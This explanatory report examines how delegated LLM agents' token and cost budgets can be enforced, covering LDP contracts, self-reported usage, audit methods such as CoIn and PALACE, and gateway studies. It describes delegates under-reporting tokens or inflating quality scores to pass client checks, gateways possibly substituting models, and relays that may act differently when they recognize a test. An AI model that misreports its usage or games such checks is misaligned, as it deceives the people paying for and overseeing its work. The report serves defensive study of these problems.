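# Enforcing budgets and constraints on delegated LLM work: client-side checks, runtime limits, signed receipts and billing

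## Delegation contracts and what best-effort enforcement means

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next, such as which tool to call, what to write or when to stop. Agents increasingly delegate parts of their work to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a card with its skills and accept tasks from outside, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Neither gives the delegating agent a standard way to cap what a task may consume. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a four-agent research system without such a cap, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

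A delegation contract is one attempt to supply the missing limit. It is a machine-readable statement of a task's objective, budget, deadline and constraints, sent with the task. It is easy to write the limit down but harder to check whether the other agent kept to it, because the agent that delegated the task often gets the cost figures only from the agent that did the work. The value of any check therefore depends on who produced the figures it uses.

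### Who counts the tokens

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm asks the firm's agent for a briefing on a company. The agent keeps most of the job but passes one piece, a summary of the latest quarterly report, to an agent that a document-analysis firm runs. The analyst is the user. The investment firm's agent is the delegator, or client, which hands out the task and checks the result. The document firm's agent is the delegate. The delegate sends text to a provider, the company that runs the language model. It may do so through a gateway, a service that forwards model calls between clients and providers (some papers call it a relay or a broker).

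Providers usually bill by the token, the unit of text that models read and write, often a short word or part of a longer one. Ye and Tan divide a task's tokens into input, reasoning and output. Reasoning tokens are the working that a model writes before its answer, and they are called hidden when the provider bills for them without showing them to the user. The task largely fixes the input, so the controllable part of a budget is the total minus the input tokens.

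Metering means counting tokens, which is separate from reporting the count. In the example, the provider meters and sends the count back with its response. A gateway may copy the count into its own logs, and the document firm may or may not pass it on to the investment firm. Envoy, an open-source network proxy that can serve as a gateway, extracts these counts from provider responses, and Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)* describes every value as provider-reported and not independently verified. Any figure that reaches the investment firm is therefore second-hand at best. Settlement, in which the parties fix and pay the charges, is a separate process. The provider bills the document firm, and the document firm bills the investment firm on whatever terms the two firms have agreed.

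### The contract, field by field

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) introduced the LLM Delegate Protocol, which lets agents share more about themselves than a list of skills. Each delegate publishes an identity card with its model family, quality scores and cost hints. The two sides open a session, the delegator submits a task, and the delegate returns a result. The draft standard, *LDP Protocol Specification (RFC)* (Prakash, 2026), requires the delegate to send a provenance record with every result. This metadata includes the delegate's identifier, the model version and a flag for whether anyone has verified the output.

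Prakash (2026) added contracts the same month, in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, as an optional field on the message that submits a task. A delegate whose software does not recognize the field ignores it and does the task anyway. LDP's *Changelog* (2026) lists the code under version 0.2.0, dated 15 March. The middle column below gives the paper's example contract, which also fits the investment firm's task. The last column shows what LDP's reference code does with each field once a result comes back.

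| Field | Example | What the client checks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Summarize the quarterly report | Nothing |
| Success criteria | At most 300 words; revenue figures included | Nothing |
| Token budget | 6,000 tokens | The token count in the provenance record |
| Cost budget | $0.05 | The cost in the provenance record |
| Safety constraints | No speculative projections | Nothing |
| Delegation depth | 2 | Nothing |
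| Deadline | 15 March 2026, 18:00 UTC | The client's own clock |

Delegation depth limits how many times the task can be passed on to further delegates. The token and dollar budgets run out together at an average price of about $8.33 per million tokens. With a more expensive model, the money runs out first.

Client-side validation means that the delegator checks the returned result and the reported figures, which LDP does with three comparisons. Two of them use numbers from the provenance record. If the record has no token count, LDP's code skips that comparison and logs no violation. The third, the deadline check, is the only one that uses evidence the delegator produces itself. It uses the time when the client processes the result, so a client that asks for the result late can flag a delegate that finished before the deadline. As for the empty rows, Prakash concedes that success criteria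 are free-form strings that no machine can verify, and that the software records delegation depth but doesn't enforce it at runtime.

Every contract also carries a failure policy. Under `fail_closed`, the client rejects a result that breaks the contract and returns an error instead. Under `fail_open`, it is meant to accept the result and log the violation. But in the streaming mode of LDP's code, where the client polls for progress once a second, the client lists the violations and then discards the list, so a `fail_open` result comes through with no record of them.

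### A 6,000-token budget and an 8,200-token result

In Prakash's example, a delegator submits a summarization task with a limit of 6,000 tokens and the `fail_closed` policy. The delegate does the work and reports using 8,200 tokens. The client compares the two numbers and returns a `CONTRACT_VIOLATED` error. Its category, "policy", means that other software should escalate the problem instead of retrying the task automatically. The error includes the delegate's output in a field named `partial_output`, though the summary may well be complete. The delegator can then read the output, override the policy and use it, or send the task to a cheaper delegate.

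By this point the delegate has already used 8,200 tokens. Nothing stopped it at 6,000, and no field of the contract specifies who pays for the other 2,200. The delegator has a rule for handling the overrun, but it knows about the overrun only because the delegate reported it.

The contract and its checks add little overhead. Prakash measured 0.45 microseconds per result for the deadline and budget checks. The contract increases the size of a task message from 972 bytes to 1,497 and adds about 4 microseconds to encoding. A language model takes between half a second and five seconds to respond, so the checks take less than a millionth of that time. They are fast because the client only compares numbers it already holds and gathers no evidence of its own about what the delegate consumed.

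### Best effort, prevention, detection, deterrence

Prakash describes the mechanism as "policy expression, not platform enforcement" and lists "Best-effort policy enforcement" among the paper's limitations. Prakash explains that delegates can misreport their token use and ignore constraints, and concludes that "Client-side validation cannot detect all violations". The paper proposes "Runtime enforcement, cryptographic resource-consumption receipts, or platform-level billing integration" as the next step, but does not elaborate on these remedies or build any of them. LDP's changelog lists no release after 0.2.0.

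Runtime enforcement puts a component outside the delegate that can measure or block the delegate's actions while it works. A cryptographic receipt, or signed receipt, is a digitally signed record of resource use. The signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. Some receipt designs also use a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The signed statement that carries this proof is called an attestation. Billing integration ties the budget to the payment platform's records, so enforcement relies less on the delegate's own account of its spending.

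Best-effort enforcement catches some violations but does not guarantee that it will catch them all. Three stronger aims are useful for comparison.

Prevention stops a violation before it costs anything. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 budget overruns and presents a software library meant to prevent them, includes a test of prevention. The library and Ye and Tan's contract system each refused 30 out of 30 runs before any call reached a provider, so neither overspent. The LDP check cannot prevent overspending this way because it runs after the result arrives.

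Detection finds a violation after it has happened. A checker can guarantee detection only if it has evidence that the violator cannot influence. The LDP client has such evidence for lateness but not for token use, so it can reliably detect token overruns only when delegates report honestly. This is still useful because a runaway loop or a badly chosen model can push a task over budget without anyone intending to cheat.

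Deterrence makes a violation unprofitable but still possible. According to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), agents stop benefiting from exaggerating their abilities once they lose more by keeping up the exaggeration, through tests and repeated dealings, than they gain from it once. A contract check can add to that loss only if violations are discovered often enough.

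An earlier check is not necessarily a stronger one. The agent library car_multi totals its agents' spending and refuses to start a new agent once the total passes a limit. But the totals come from the components that run the agents, and car_multi's *budget.rs* describes the underlying token figures as self-reported and not a trust boundary. If those figures are too low, car_multi can keep starting agents after actual spending has passed the limit.

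### What self-reports do to decisions

Quality scores, like token counts, are self-reported, and there is some experimental evidence of what happens when decisions rely on them. LDP's identity cards include a quality score for each skill, and its router, which picks a delegate for a task, can choose by that score. In the basic case, the score is whatever the delegate claims.

Prakash simulated ten delegates with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven claimed a score within 0.02 of the truth. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to rank above every honest delegate. Over 100 tasks for each method, a router that chose at random got an average quality of 0.68. A router that chose the highest claim got 0.55, because it always picked one of the three inflators, however many good delegates were in the pool. Prakash calls this the provenance paradox, in which information that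 should improve the choice makes it worse than having no information.

A third router was given the true quality scores and scored 0.95. Prakash calls this method "attested", a looser use of the word than the hardware sense above, but the simulation contained no attester. The result is an upper bound on what honest information could achieve, and the simulation did not test whether a real attester could supply that information.

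The paradox also depends on how many delegates are dishonest and how much they exaggerate. Prakash reran the simulation in 36 configurations, varying both factors and the size of the pool. Choosing by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random in 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of delegates were dishonest and their exaggeration was medium or large. When exaggeration was mild, choosing by claimed quality could still beat choosing at random. The main experiment meets the conditions for the paradox, since three of its ten delegates were dishonest and their exaggeration was large.

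The evidence from real models is limited. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a handicapped Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. The handicapped Haiku claimed the highest quality, 0.95, so claim-based routing sent it every task. On 10 reasoning tasks judged by Sonnet, that routing averaged 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice. The direction of this difference matches the simulation, but sending every task to Sonnet, supposedly the best model, also averaged 9.30. Because the test did not distinguish Sonnet from a random mix that included the handicapped model, the 0.4-point gap is weak evidence against claim-based routing. Sonnet was also grading its own answers along with those of the other models.

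An earlier experiment, in Prakash's first LDP paper, looked at a later stage, where a model combines answers from three delegates. The combined answers scored 7.85 out of 10 with no confidence data, and 6.85 when one delegate's confidence was inflated to 0.99 and falsely marked as verified. There were only 15 tasks and the scores varied widely, so chance could account for the gap. Still, the set-up illustrates a risk in LDP, where the "verified" mark travels in the same provenance record that the delegate sends and is only as reliable as whoever filled it in.

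Mittal explains the general pattern with the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons. Buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw. Similarly, a delegate that spends money on being reliable publishes the same advertisement as one that only claims to be reliable, so it earns nothing extra for the expense. Mittal's argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements.

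Neither of Prakash's papers tested false token counts, so the size of any similar effect on budgets is unknown. Still, a delegate can gain by under-reporting its usage. Suppose two delegates take the same task with a 6,000-token limit and a `fail_closed` policy. One uses 6,300 tokens, reports 6,300, and gets an error. The other uses 8,200, reports 5,900, and is accepted. If the delegator then prefers delegates with clean records, it will give the next task to the second one.

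## Why some violations leave nothing for the client to check

A more sophisticated check of the 6,000-token limit would still have accepted the delegate that used 8,200 tokens and reported 5,900. The data that reached the client did not include the actual usage, and no client-side check can recover information missing from the data it receives.

### Two executions, one set of data

The argument's first premise is that a client's verdict depends only on the data the client holds: the result, its arrival time, the reported usage and the client's own records, such as the contract and notes on earlier tasks. The second is that some execution that keeps the contract and some execution that breaks it leave the client with exactly the same data. If both hold, the client reaches the same verdict on both executions. It either accepts both and misses a violation, or rejects both, including the one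 that kept the contract.

Two different executions of the quarterly report summary can produce identical messages to the investment firm's agent. In the first, the document firm's agent reads the report, writes 280 words and returns them at 17:40 UTC. It uses 5,900 tokens, and it reports 5,900 tokens and a cost of $0.049. In the second, the agent discards a poor first draft and starts again, using 8,200 tokens at a cost of about $0.068. It returns the same 280 words at 17:40 and still reports 5,900 tokens and $0.049. The investment firm's agent could check that the reported token count and cost agree, but that would only catch a delegate that changed one figure without changing the other to match.

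Changing the rule doesn't help. With a 5,000-token limit, the honest delegate fails, while the dishonest one reads the new limit in the contract and reports 4,900. If the client instead rejects these data at random with probability *q*, it rejects the honest delegate with probability *q* and misses the violation with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. LDP's budget check sets *q* to zero, so it always misses this violation.

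In practice the data from the two kinds of execution may differ slightly. An 8,200-token run usually takes longer than a 5,900-token run, so arrival times could help the client tell them apart. The two error rates then add up to at least 1 − *d*, where *d* is the largest difference between the two kinds of execution in the probability of any event the client can observe. If the best available clue is a slow response, and slow responses are 10 percentage points more common among over-budget runs, the error rates still add up to at least 0.9. A client that doesn't know the delegate's model or hardware will also struggle to judge which responses are slow.

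*The Fault Detection Problem*, by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, proves a general version of this argument for networks of computers that exchange messages. Their detector must expose a faulty computer whenever a fault occurs and must not keep accusing correct ones. They call a fault non-observable if a correct execution is consistent with all the information available to the observing computers. No detector can meet both requirements for such a fault, because it would have to accuse a computer in the faulty execution and none in the correct one, using the same information. The proof assumes that every message carries proof of its sender, so the result does not depend on forged messages. An under-reported token count fits the definition, because an honest delegate could have sent the same message.

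Some false reports do contradict other evidence. Suppose the quarterly report is 4,000 tokens long and the summary is 400. A delegate that claims to have used 3,000 tokens has either given a false count or skipped part of the report. In a similar example from Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, two computers each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which sends the total to a fourth. If the fourth receives 23, it knows that at least one of the other three is faulty, but not which. In the summarization task, this kind of reasoning gives the client a minimum of 4,400 tokens, but not the maximum it needs to enforce a budget.

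The client could also treat a missing count as a breach, which LDP's code does not do, but a dishonest delegate would then report a made-up number.

### What each constraint leaves for the client to see

LDP's reference code checks the two budgets and the deadline. The table below uses the same example contract to show what a client could check even with the best possible software. The last two constraints are not in Prakash's example, but a delegator could write constraints like them into the free-form safety field.

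| Constraint | Evidence the client has | What the client can establish |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 words | The summary | Whether the delegate complied |
| Revenue figures included | The summary and the quarterly report | Whether the figures are there and correct |
| Deadline of 18:00 UTC | The client's own clock | Whether the result arrived in time |
| 6,000 tokens | The delegate's report | Whether the reported figure is under the limit |
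| $0.05 | The delegate's report | Whether the reported figure is under the limit |
| No speculative projections | The summary and a reader's judgement | A reasoned opinion |
| Delegation depth of 2 | Nothing in the summary | Nothing |
| No retention of the client's data | Nothing in the summary | Nothing |
| No outside tools | Nothing in the summary | Nothing |

The engineering needed to check the word limit and the revenue figures is unfinished. Prakash proposes a formal language for success criteria so that a program could test conditions such as word count, output format and required fields.

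The ban on speculative projections is harder to check, since two readers may disagree about whether a sentence on recovering margins is speculation. But the client has the sentence and can show it to a second reader, human or model. A second reader wouldn't help the client check the token count, because they would see only the same number.

Prakash suggests checking delegation depth by counting the entries in the lineage chain, the provenance record's list of delegates that handled the task. This works if every delegate adds itself to the list. If the document firm passes the job through three subcontractors and lists only itself, the chain has one entry and the client finds no breach.

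Clients have even less to check when the violation is data retention. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 20 relays but did not measure retention, because a relay can store a conversation and still return a correct answer. The study did catch violations of tool permissions. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools. The researchers could see those calls because the relays sent them back to the client. A delegate that runs a search tool on its own servers can return just the finished summary, without showing the client the tool call.

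### False reports, overruns, waste and ignored constraints

False reports, honest overruns, unnecessary consumption and silently ignored constraints are different problems with token budgets, and better token counts would solve only some of them.

A false report misstates actual use, and whether the delegate gains by overstating or understating it depends on how the delegator pays. A delegate with a usage limit and a fixed fee gains by reporting too little, while a provider that charges by the token gains by reporting too much. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider can overreport tokens without changing the output. If a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. A client who sees the whole output therefore still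 can't tell from it how many tokens the model generated.

Both incentives apply when a delegate is paid per reported token but gets nothing if it reports more than 6,000. It then gains by reporting 5,900 tokens whether it used 3,000 or 8,200. If the delegate is willing to lie, the client can't tell from this figure whether it stayed within the limit.

If the delegate instead exceeds the budget and honestly reports all 8,200 tokens, the client already has the true figure, so better evidence would add nothing. The client still needs a payment rule or a way to stop the work in time.

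Waste is real consumption that the task didn't need. A delegate might use 5,900 tokens on a summary, and report 5,900, when 3,000 would have produced an equally good one. The report is accurate and the delegate has kept the contract. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes the same problem with model providers, who can increase a model's token use by changing the system prompt, how inputs are handled, how the model picks each token, or the model's parameters. Checks of token accounting miss this because the model did process the tokens. The paper does not claim that any provider it tested does this.

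Economists call goods and services of this kind credence goods, meaning that the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a customer may be able to tell whether a repair was necessary by looking at the defect in the replaced part. A discarded draft could provide similar evidence, but the client would have to get it from the delegate, which could invent one.

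A delegate can also waste its budget without bad intentions, and still report every token correctly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run of a problem to the next cheapest, then levelled off.

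Preventing waste with a tight budget requires a good estimate of what the task should cost. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, built a predictor from four coding tasks and gave it one trial run of a fifth task. Its typical error on the fifth task was 36%. To cover the true cost in 90% of cases, Smékal had to multiply the prediction by 1.9. A budget with that much slack leaves plenty of room for unnecessary work, and a tighter one would reject some delegates that wasted nothing.

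A delegate can ignore some constraints without any effect on the output. The document firm might keep a copy of confidential notes that came with the task, or send them to a subcontractor, while using 4,500 tokens and correctly reporting that number. Even a perfect token meter would show nothing unusual, so a remedy for false token counts can leave this problem unsolved.

### Repeat business, hidden tests, re-runs and honest delegates

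A client that gives the same delegate hundreds of tasks can look for patterns across its reports, but these patterns don't prove a violation. If 190 out of 200 reports put usage between 5,700 and 6,000 tokens, the client has some reason for suspicion, but an honest delegate that watches its budget and stops near the limit would produce the same cluster. A dishonest delegate can also vary its figures to avoid a cluster. The argument about two executions applies to a whole history of messages as well as to a single one.

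Repetition does let the client punish cheating by withdrawing future work. In game theory, folk theorems show that the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation between players who meet repeatedly. The players still need some way to find out who cheated. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, derives a condition that specifies which cheating must be detectable, and interprets it as the weakest such requirement for results of this kind.

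Hidden tests, Rahman's main subject, are a better answer. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. She is too busy to check his work, so he could skip the count and report that all is well. To prevent this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. If she takes money half the time, Bob always earns his wage by counting but only half the time by guessing. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, uses a version of this when it mixes images of known quality into the work.

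The method works well for checking quality but poorly for checking token counts. To check quality, the investment firm could send a report it has already summarized and see whether the delegate finds the important figures. Ann knows the right answer because she took the money herself, but the firm doesn't know how many tokens the delegate used, even on a test task.

Tests can detect violations of some of the other hidden constraints. A delegator could add a unique link to a confidential document, pointing to a web server the delegator runs, and watch for visits from unfamiliar servers. Such visits would suggest that the document had been passed on. Any of these tests fails if the delegate can recognize it, and Wu and colleagues assume that relays may behave differently when they recognize a test.

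Running the task again and comparing token counts is also a weak check, because honestly reported counts vary widely between runs. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, with the same model and the same problem, the most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Smékal found a narrower spread in 2,700 runs of one model on five coding tasks. Identical repeats had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so if costs are log-normally distributed, roughly two-thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.34 of the median.

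The false report in the example is off by a similar factor, 1.39 (8,200 versus 5,900). Under the same assumption, two honestly reported runs would differ by at least this much about 43% of the time, so a single re-run can't refute the report. Both studies measured coding agents. Usage probably varies less for a short summary, so a re-run would be more informative there.

Re-running many tasks can reveal consistent under-reporting. If the delegate always under-reports by a factor of 1.39, about twenty comparisons would make the pattern hard to explain by chance. This assumes that the client runs the same model with the same instructions and tools. Otherwise, a persistent gap may mean that the delegate is more efficient. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The client also pays for the work twice,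 and if it can do the work itself with the same set-up, it has less reason to delegate.

Many delegates have no motive to lie. If an investment firm's agent delegates to another agent in the same firm, for example, the simple comparison in LDP works as intended. But the client's check on token use is only as reliable as its reasons for trusting the delegate, and those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the token count.

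An honest delegate can also report the wrong figure. It might leave out failed attempts or a subcontractor's tokens, or ask its model to estimate the total instead of copying the provider's count. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting a task, the predictions were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best. Estimates made after the work might be better, but these results are a reason to prefer the provider's count.

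### Payment can depend only on what both sides observe

Economists use the term moral hazard for the general problem in which one party takes actions that affect another party, who can't observe them. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) works out which information can help. In its model, an agent privately chooses an effort *a*, which together with luck produces an outcome *x*. The principal, who hired the agent, sees only the outcome, so the payment has to be a function of the outcome alone, *s*(*x*). This is worse for the two of them than a contract based on effort, because the payment must rise and fall with the outcome to give the agent a reason to work, and the agent then carries the risk of bad luck.

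Suppose both parties can also observe a signal *y*, so that the payment becomes *s*(*x*, *y*). Holmstrom proves that the signal can make both of them better off if and only if it is informative about effort in a way that the outcome is not. The signal is useless when the joint probability of outcome and signal splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*)

Here effort appears only in *h*, which doesn't contain the signal, so once the principal knows the outcome, the signal adds no information about effort. In Holmstrom's example of a useful signal, a repairman looks after only some of a machine's components. If the owner can find out which component failed, the contract can pay the repairman more when that component was outside the repairman's control.

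In the delegation example, *a* is the way the delegate works, *x* is the summary and *y* is the token count. A provider's count depends on how the delegate worked, so it is useful in a contract. If the delegate reports 5,900 whatever it did, the figure doesn't depend on *a*. The probability then splits as in the formula, and a payment rule that uses the figure can do no better than one that ignores it. Holmstrom's model doesn't include signals that the agent makes up, so this applies his condition to a case the paper doesn't cover. Real delegates fall between these two cases, and the figure is more useful when more of them report honestly.

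The theorem implies that even a noisy signal has some value if it is informative and costs nothing to obtain. Random checks can also make the agent comply, even if they are very rare, as long as each check reveals the action exactly and the principal can impose a large enough penalty. But both parties have to observe the signal, so they can't base a payment on a token log that only the provider can read.

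Sometimes the parties can change the deal so that the client no longer needs to check the hidden quantity. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, meaning one who cares only about average earnings, because dividing the risk correctly is enough to solve the problem. If the document firm charged $0.05 per summary and paid for its own tokens, the investment firm would have no reason to count them. But the document firm would then profit from using a cheaper model or reading less carefully, so the investment firm would have to watch quality more closely. A flat fee also wouldn't stop the document firm from retaining data or delegating the work further.

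Artola Velasco and colleagues similarly propose that providers charge by the character. They prove that if a bill is the sum of its tokens' prices, only pricing each token in proportion to its number of characters removes the incentive to misreport how a text splits into tokens. The buyer can count the characters in the output but not in hidden reasoning, so the proposal doesn't settle what to charge for that reasoning.

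If the delegator still cares about token use or a hidden constraint, a remedy has to add an observation that the delegate doesn't control. Statistical audits also need one, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that providers must share information about how the model generated its output with a trusted auditor. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's impossibility result holds when the only available evidence concerns messages that computers sent and received, and they note that it may fail in systems that can produce evidence of other facts. A provider's own count, a monitor between the delegate and the model, or the records of whoever pays the provider could each supply such evidence. The delegate's signature on its own report could not, because the delegate chose the figure of 5,900 that it signed.

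## What outside measurement of token use can show

Researchers can gather evidence outside a delegate's control by buying a service as ordinary customers and comparing what they receive with a reference. Two groups did this with gateways in 2026. A gateway is easier to test than a delegate because researchers can send the same request to the model provider's official API, which programs use to call the model directly. The investment firm has no such reference for the document firm. But the document firm may buy its model calls through a gateway, and an error in the gateway's token count would then carry over into the figure the investment firm receives.

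### Gateway charges against the gateways' own figures

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways with a set of checks called GateScope. They ran a scripted 25-turn conversation five times for each model on each gateway. From the usage that the gateway reported and the prices that it published, they calculated what the conversations should have cost:

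expected charge = (input − cached input) × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Providers often charge a lower rate for cached input, which is text they have recently processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the amount calculated from their own figures. One charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more. The table shows the official API, those two gateways and two of the eight that matched, with the gateways' names disguised.

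| Service | Output tokens reported | Expected charge | Actual charge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 201,060 | $2.27 | $2.27 | 0% |
| `a*ix` | 196,651 | $6.07 | $6.53 | 7.6% |
| `o*ey` | 213,446 | $6.81 | $11.09 | 62.8% |
| `o*ub` | 365,097 | $8.50 | $8.50 | 0% |
| `z*ng` | 226,935 | $10.14 | $10.14 | 0% |

Any customer who keeps records could find the two positive gaps without an outside reference. The gateway published the price, reported the usage and took the payment, and the three figures are inconsistent. An out-of-date price page or a separate fee could explain the mismatch. Lin and colleagues read the gateways' public documentation and pricing pages and found no disclosure of the practices they observed. But they present the results as a snapshot and do not try to infer what happens inside a gateway.

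A gap of zero shows only that a gateway's charge agrees with its own report. The gateway `o*ub` passed even though it reported 82% more output tokens than the official API for the same script. Longer answers, a different model or an inflated count would all produce this result. `z*ng` also passed, although it charged more than four times the official cost, mainly because its published prices are higher.

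A gateway can also charge the correct amount for one model while running another. A third gateway, `b*ie`, charged the expected amount for GPT-4o, but a classifier that identifies models from their answers attributed only 47% of the gateway's answers to GPT-4o, compared with 98% of the official API's. The researchers treat this as a sign of possible substitution, since they could not see which model produced the answers.

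### Token counts against the official API

Wu and colleagues studied 20 gateways, which they call relays, and used the official API to check the input token counts. An identical request should contain the same number of input tokens wherever the customer sends it, while the output varies from run to run.

The gateways offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten advertised lower prices than the official APIs, and ten advertised the same or higher prices. The researchers sent the same questions to the gateways and to the official APIs in October 2026, then repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The token comparison comes from the second round.

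For identical requests, five gateways reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. For one question sent to Astra, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three gateways reported 4,416, 4,416 and 4,418. Each of the three listed 4,224 of those tokens as cached.

A gateway that adds its own instructions to every request could produce this pattern, and the model would then actually process the extra text. The gateway with the largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, seemed to wrap requests in a coding assistant's set-up, which would explain the long addition. Altered accounting could produce the same reports, and the customer can't tell which happened. Three gateways reported fewer input tokens than the official API for at least one model, so the differences did not always favour the seller.

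At six gateways, the researchers could read the account balance before and after the tests. Each balance fell by the listed price of the reported usage, to the cent. Only one of these gateways, labelled R11, was also among the five with large surpluses. Its reported usage implied a charge of $1.20107, and the balance fell by $1.2011, so the customer paid for the surplus. At R11's prices, the input for the 36-token question cost about 17 times as much as 36 uncached tokens would have, but still less than a tenth of a cent. Over the whole test, cached input made up about 29% of R11's charges for Astra.

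R11 supplied both the usage figures and the balance, so the match confirms R11's arithmetic but not the number of tokens.

A surplus of this size could make an honest delegate break its contract. If the document firm made two model calls through a gateway that added 4,200 tokens to each, the additions alone would total 8,400 tokens, which is over the 6,000-token budget. The firm might get the blame even if it reported the gateway's figures accurately.

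R11 also accounted for 24 of the 30 forbidden tool calls that four gateways returned in the first round. The calls named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared but forbidden the model to use. The official APIs returned none, and no gateway returned any in the second round. The gateways may have changed the requests, the models behind them may have ignored the setting, or a conversion between response formats may have gone wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend that the customer's own software reject forbidden tool calls, whatever caused them.

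The researchers do not accuse any gateway of malicious conduct. Their sample was not random, so five in 20 is not an estimate of how common token surpluses are. One test is also not enough to establish how a gateway behaves over time. When they compared the gateways' answers with official ones, seven of the 35 gateway-model combinations they retested gained or lost a warning between rounds.

### Recounting visible text

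A customer without access to an official reference can still count the tokens in the returned text. The developers of many models publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The customer can run it on the output and compare the result with the reported count.

An honest provider may report a few more tokens than the recount. A tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way, but a model can generate the same text as a different sequence of tokens.

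A single small discrepancy proves little, so *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* proposes a test that accumulates evidence over many responses. The auditor sends a prompt, receives a text with a reported token count, and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To do this, the auditor has the model reproduce the text several times, blocking any token that would lead to different text, and weights each version by how likely the model was to produce it without the blocking.

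The evidence from response *i* is the difference between the two numbers:

*E*ᵢ = reported tokens − expected tokens

The auditor keeps a running score that starts at *M*₀ = 1 and changes with each response:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ · (1 + λ*E*ᵢ)

The constant λ sets how much each response affects the score. If the provider is honest, *E*ᵢ is zero on average, and the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. An auditor who accuses the provider only when the score passes 20 will therefore accuse an honest provider at most 5% of the time, however long the audit runs. This guarantee requires λ to be small enough that the score can't become negative.

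If the provider adds tokens, the score tends to grow. With λ = 0.07, the value the researchers used for one of their models, the score would pass 20 at the 45th response if every response showed exactly one extra token, and at the 16th if every response showed three. Real evidence is noisier, so detection times vary.

The researchers tried the test on simulated providers running three small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. They audited each honest provider 150 times, for up to 100 responses, and never accused one. They caught providers that overstated their token counts by up to about three tokens per response, and did so within roughly 70 responses. These are good results for such a small overstatement, but the researchers did not test commercial providers.

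The test needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are used to choose each token. Anyone can obtain these for an open model. For a proprietary one, the provider would have to give them to a trusted auditor. As a precedent, the paper cites Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, which lets authorities obtain the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have proved insufficient.

The larger problem for the investment firm is that the test covers only the summary, which is about 400 tokens long, while the document firm reported 5,900. The test can't check the tokens used for the report that the model read, any discarded draft or any hidden reasoning. It also measures the average error over many responses, so it can't show whether a particular bill is right.

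### Estimating hidden reasoning

When the reasoning is hidden, the customer has no text from which to check the token count. Cryptographic proofs or protected hardware could in principle verify that the count matches the computation, but without them an auditor has to use indirect evidence. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that do this, CoIn and PALACE.

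In CoIn, the provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them with a hash tree, which produces a short digital fingerprint of the whole set. The provider can later use this fingerprint to show that a particular block belonged to the set. The number of blocks supports the reported token count. A third-party auditor inspects a sample of blocks and scores how well their meaning fits with each other and with the final answer. The customer never sees the reasoning, and the provider doesn't have to reveal it to anyone except the auditor.

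PALACE uses a separate model, trained on examples from the same field, to predict from the question and answer how many reasoning tokens the answer required. The auditor flags the provider's reported count if it differs too much from the prediction. In the version adapted to a particular field, the provider supplies the training examples.

PALACE is limited because a question and its answer don't determine how much reasoning came between them. Bai and colleagues' repeated runs showed how widely actual token use can vary, so a predictor has to tolerate that variation, and an exaggerated count can fall within the tolerated range.

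The table below sets out what an auditor gets from the provider under each method, and what the auditor has to take for granted.

| Method | What the provider supplies | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Recounting visible text | The text and the reported count | The model split the text in the standard way, and every billed output token is visible |
| Sequential test | The text, the reported count and access to the model | This is the model that wrote the text, and every billed output token is visible |
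| CoIn | The committed blocks of reasoning | The model produced these blocks while answering this question |
| PALACE | The answer, the reported count and the training examples | Similar questions and answers require similar amounts of reasoning, and the examples are genuine |

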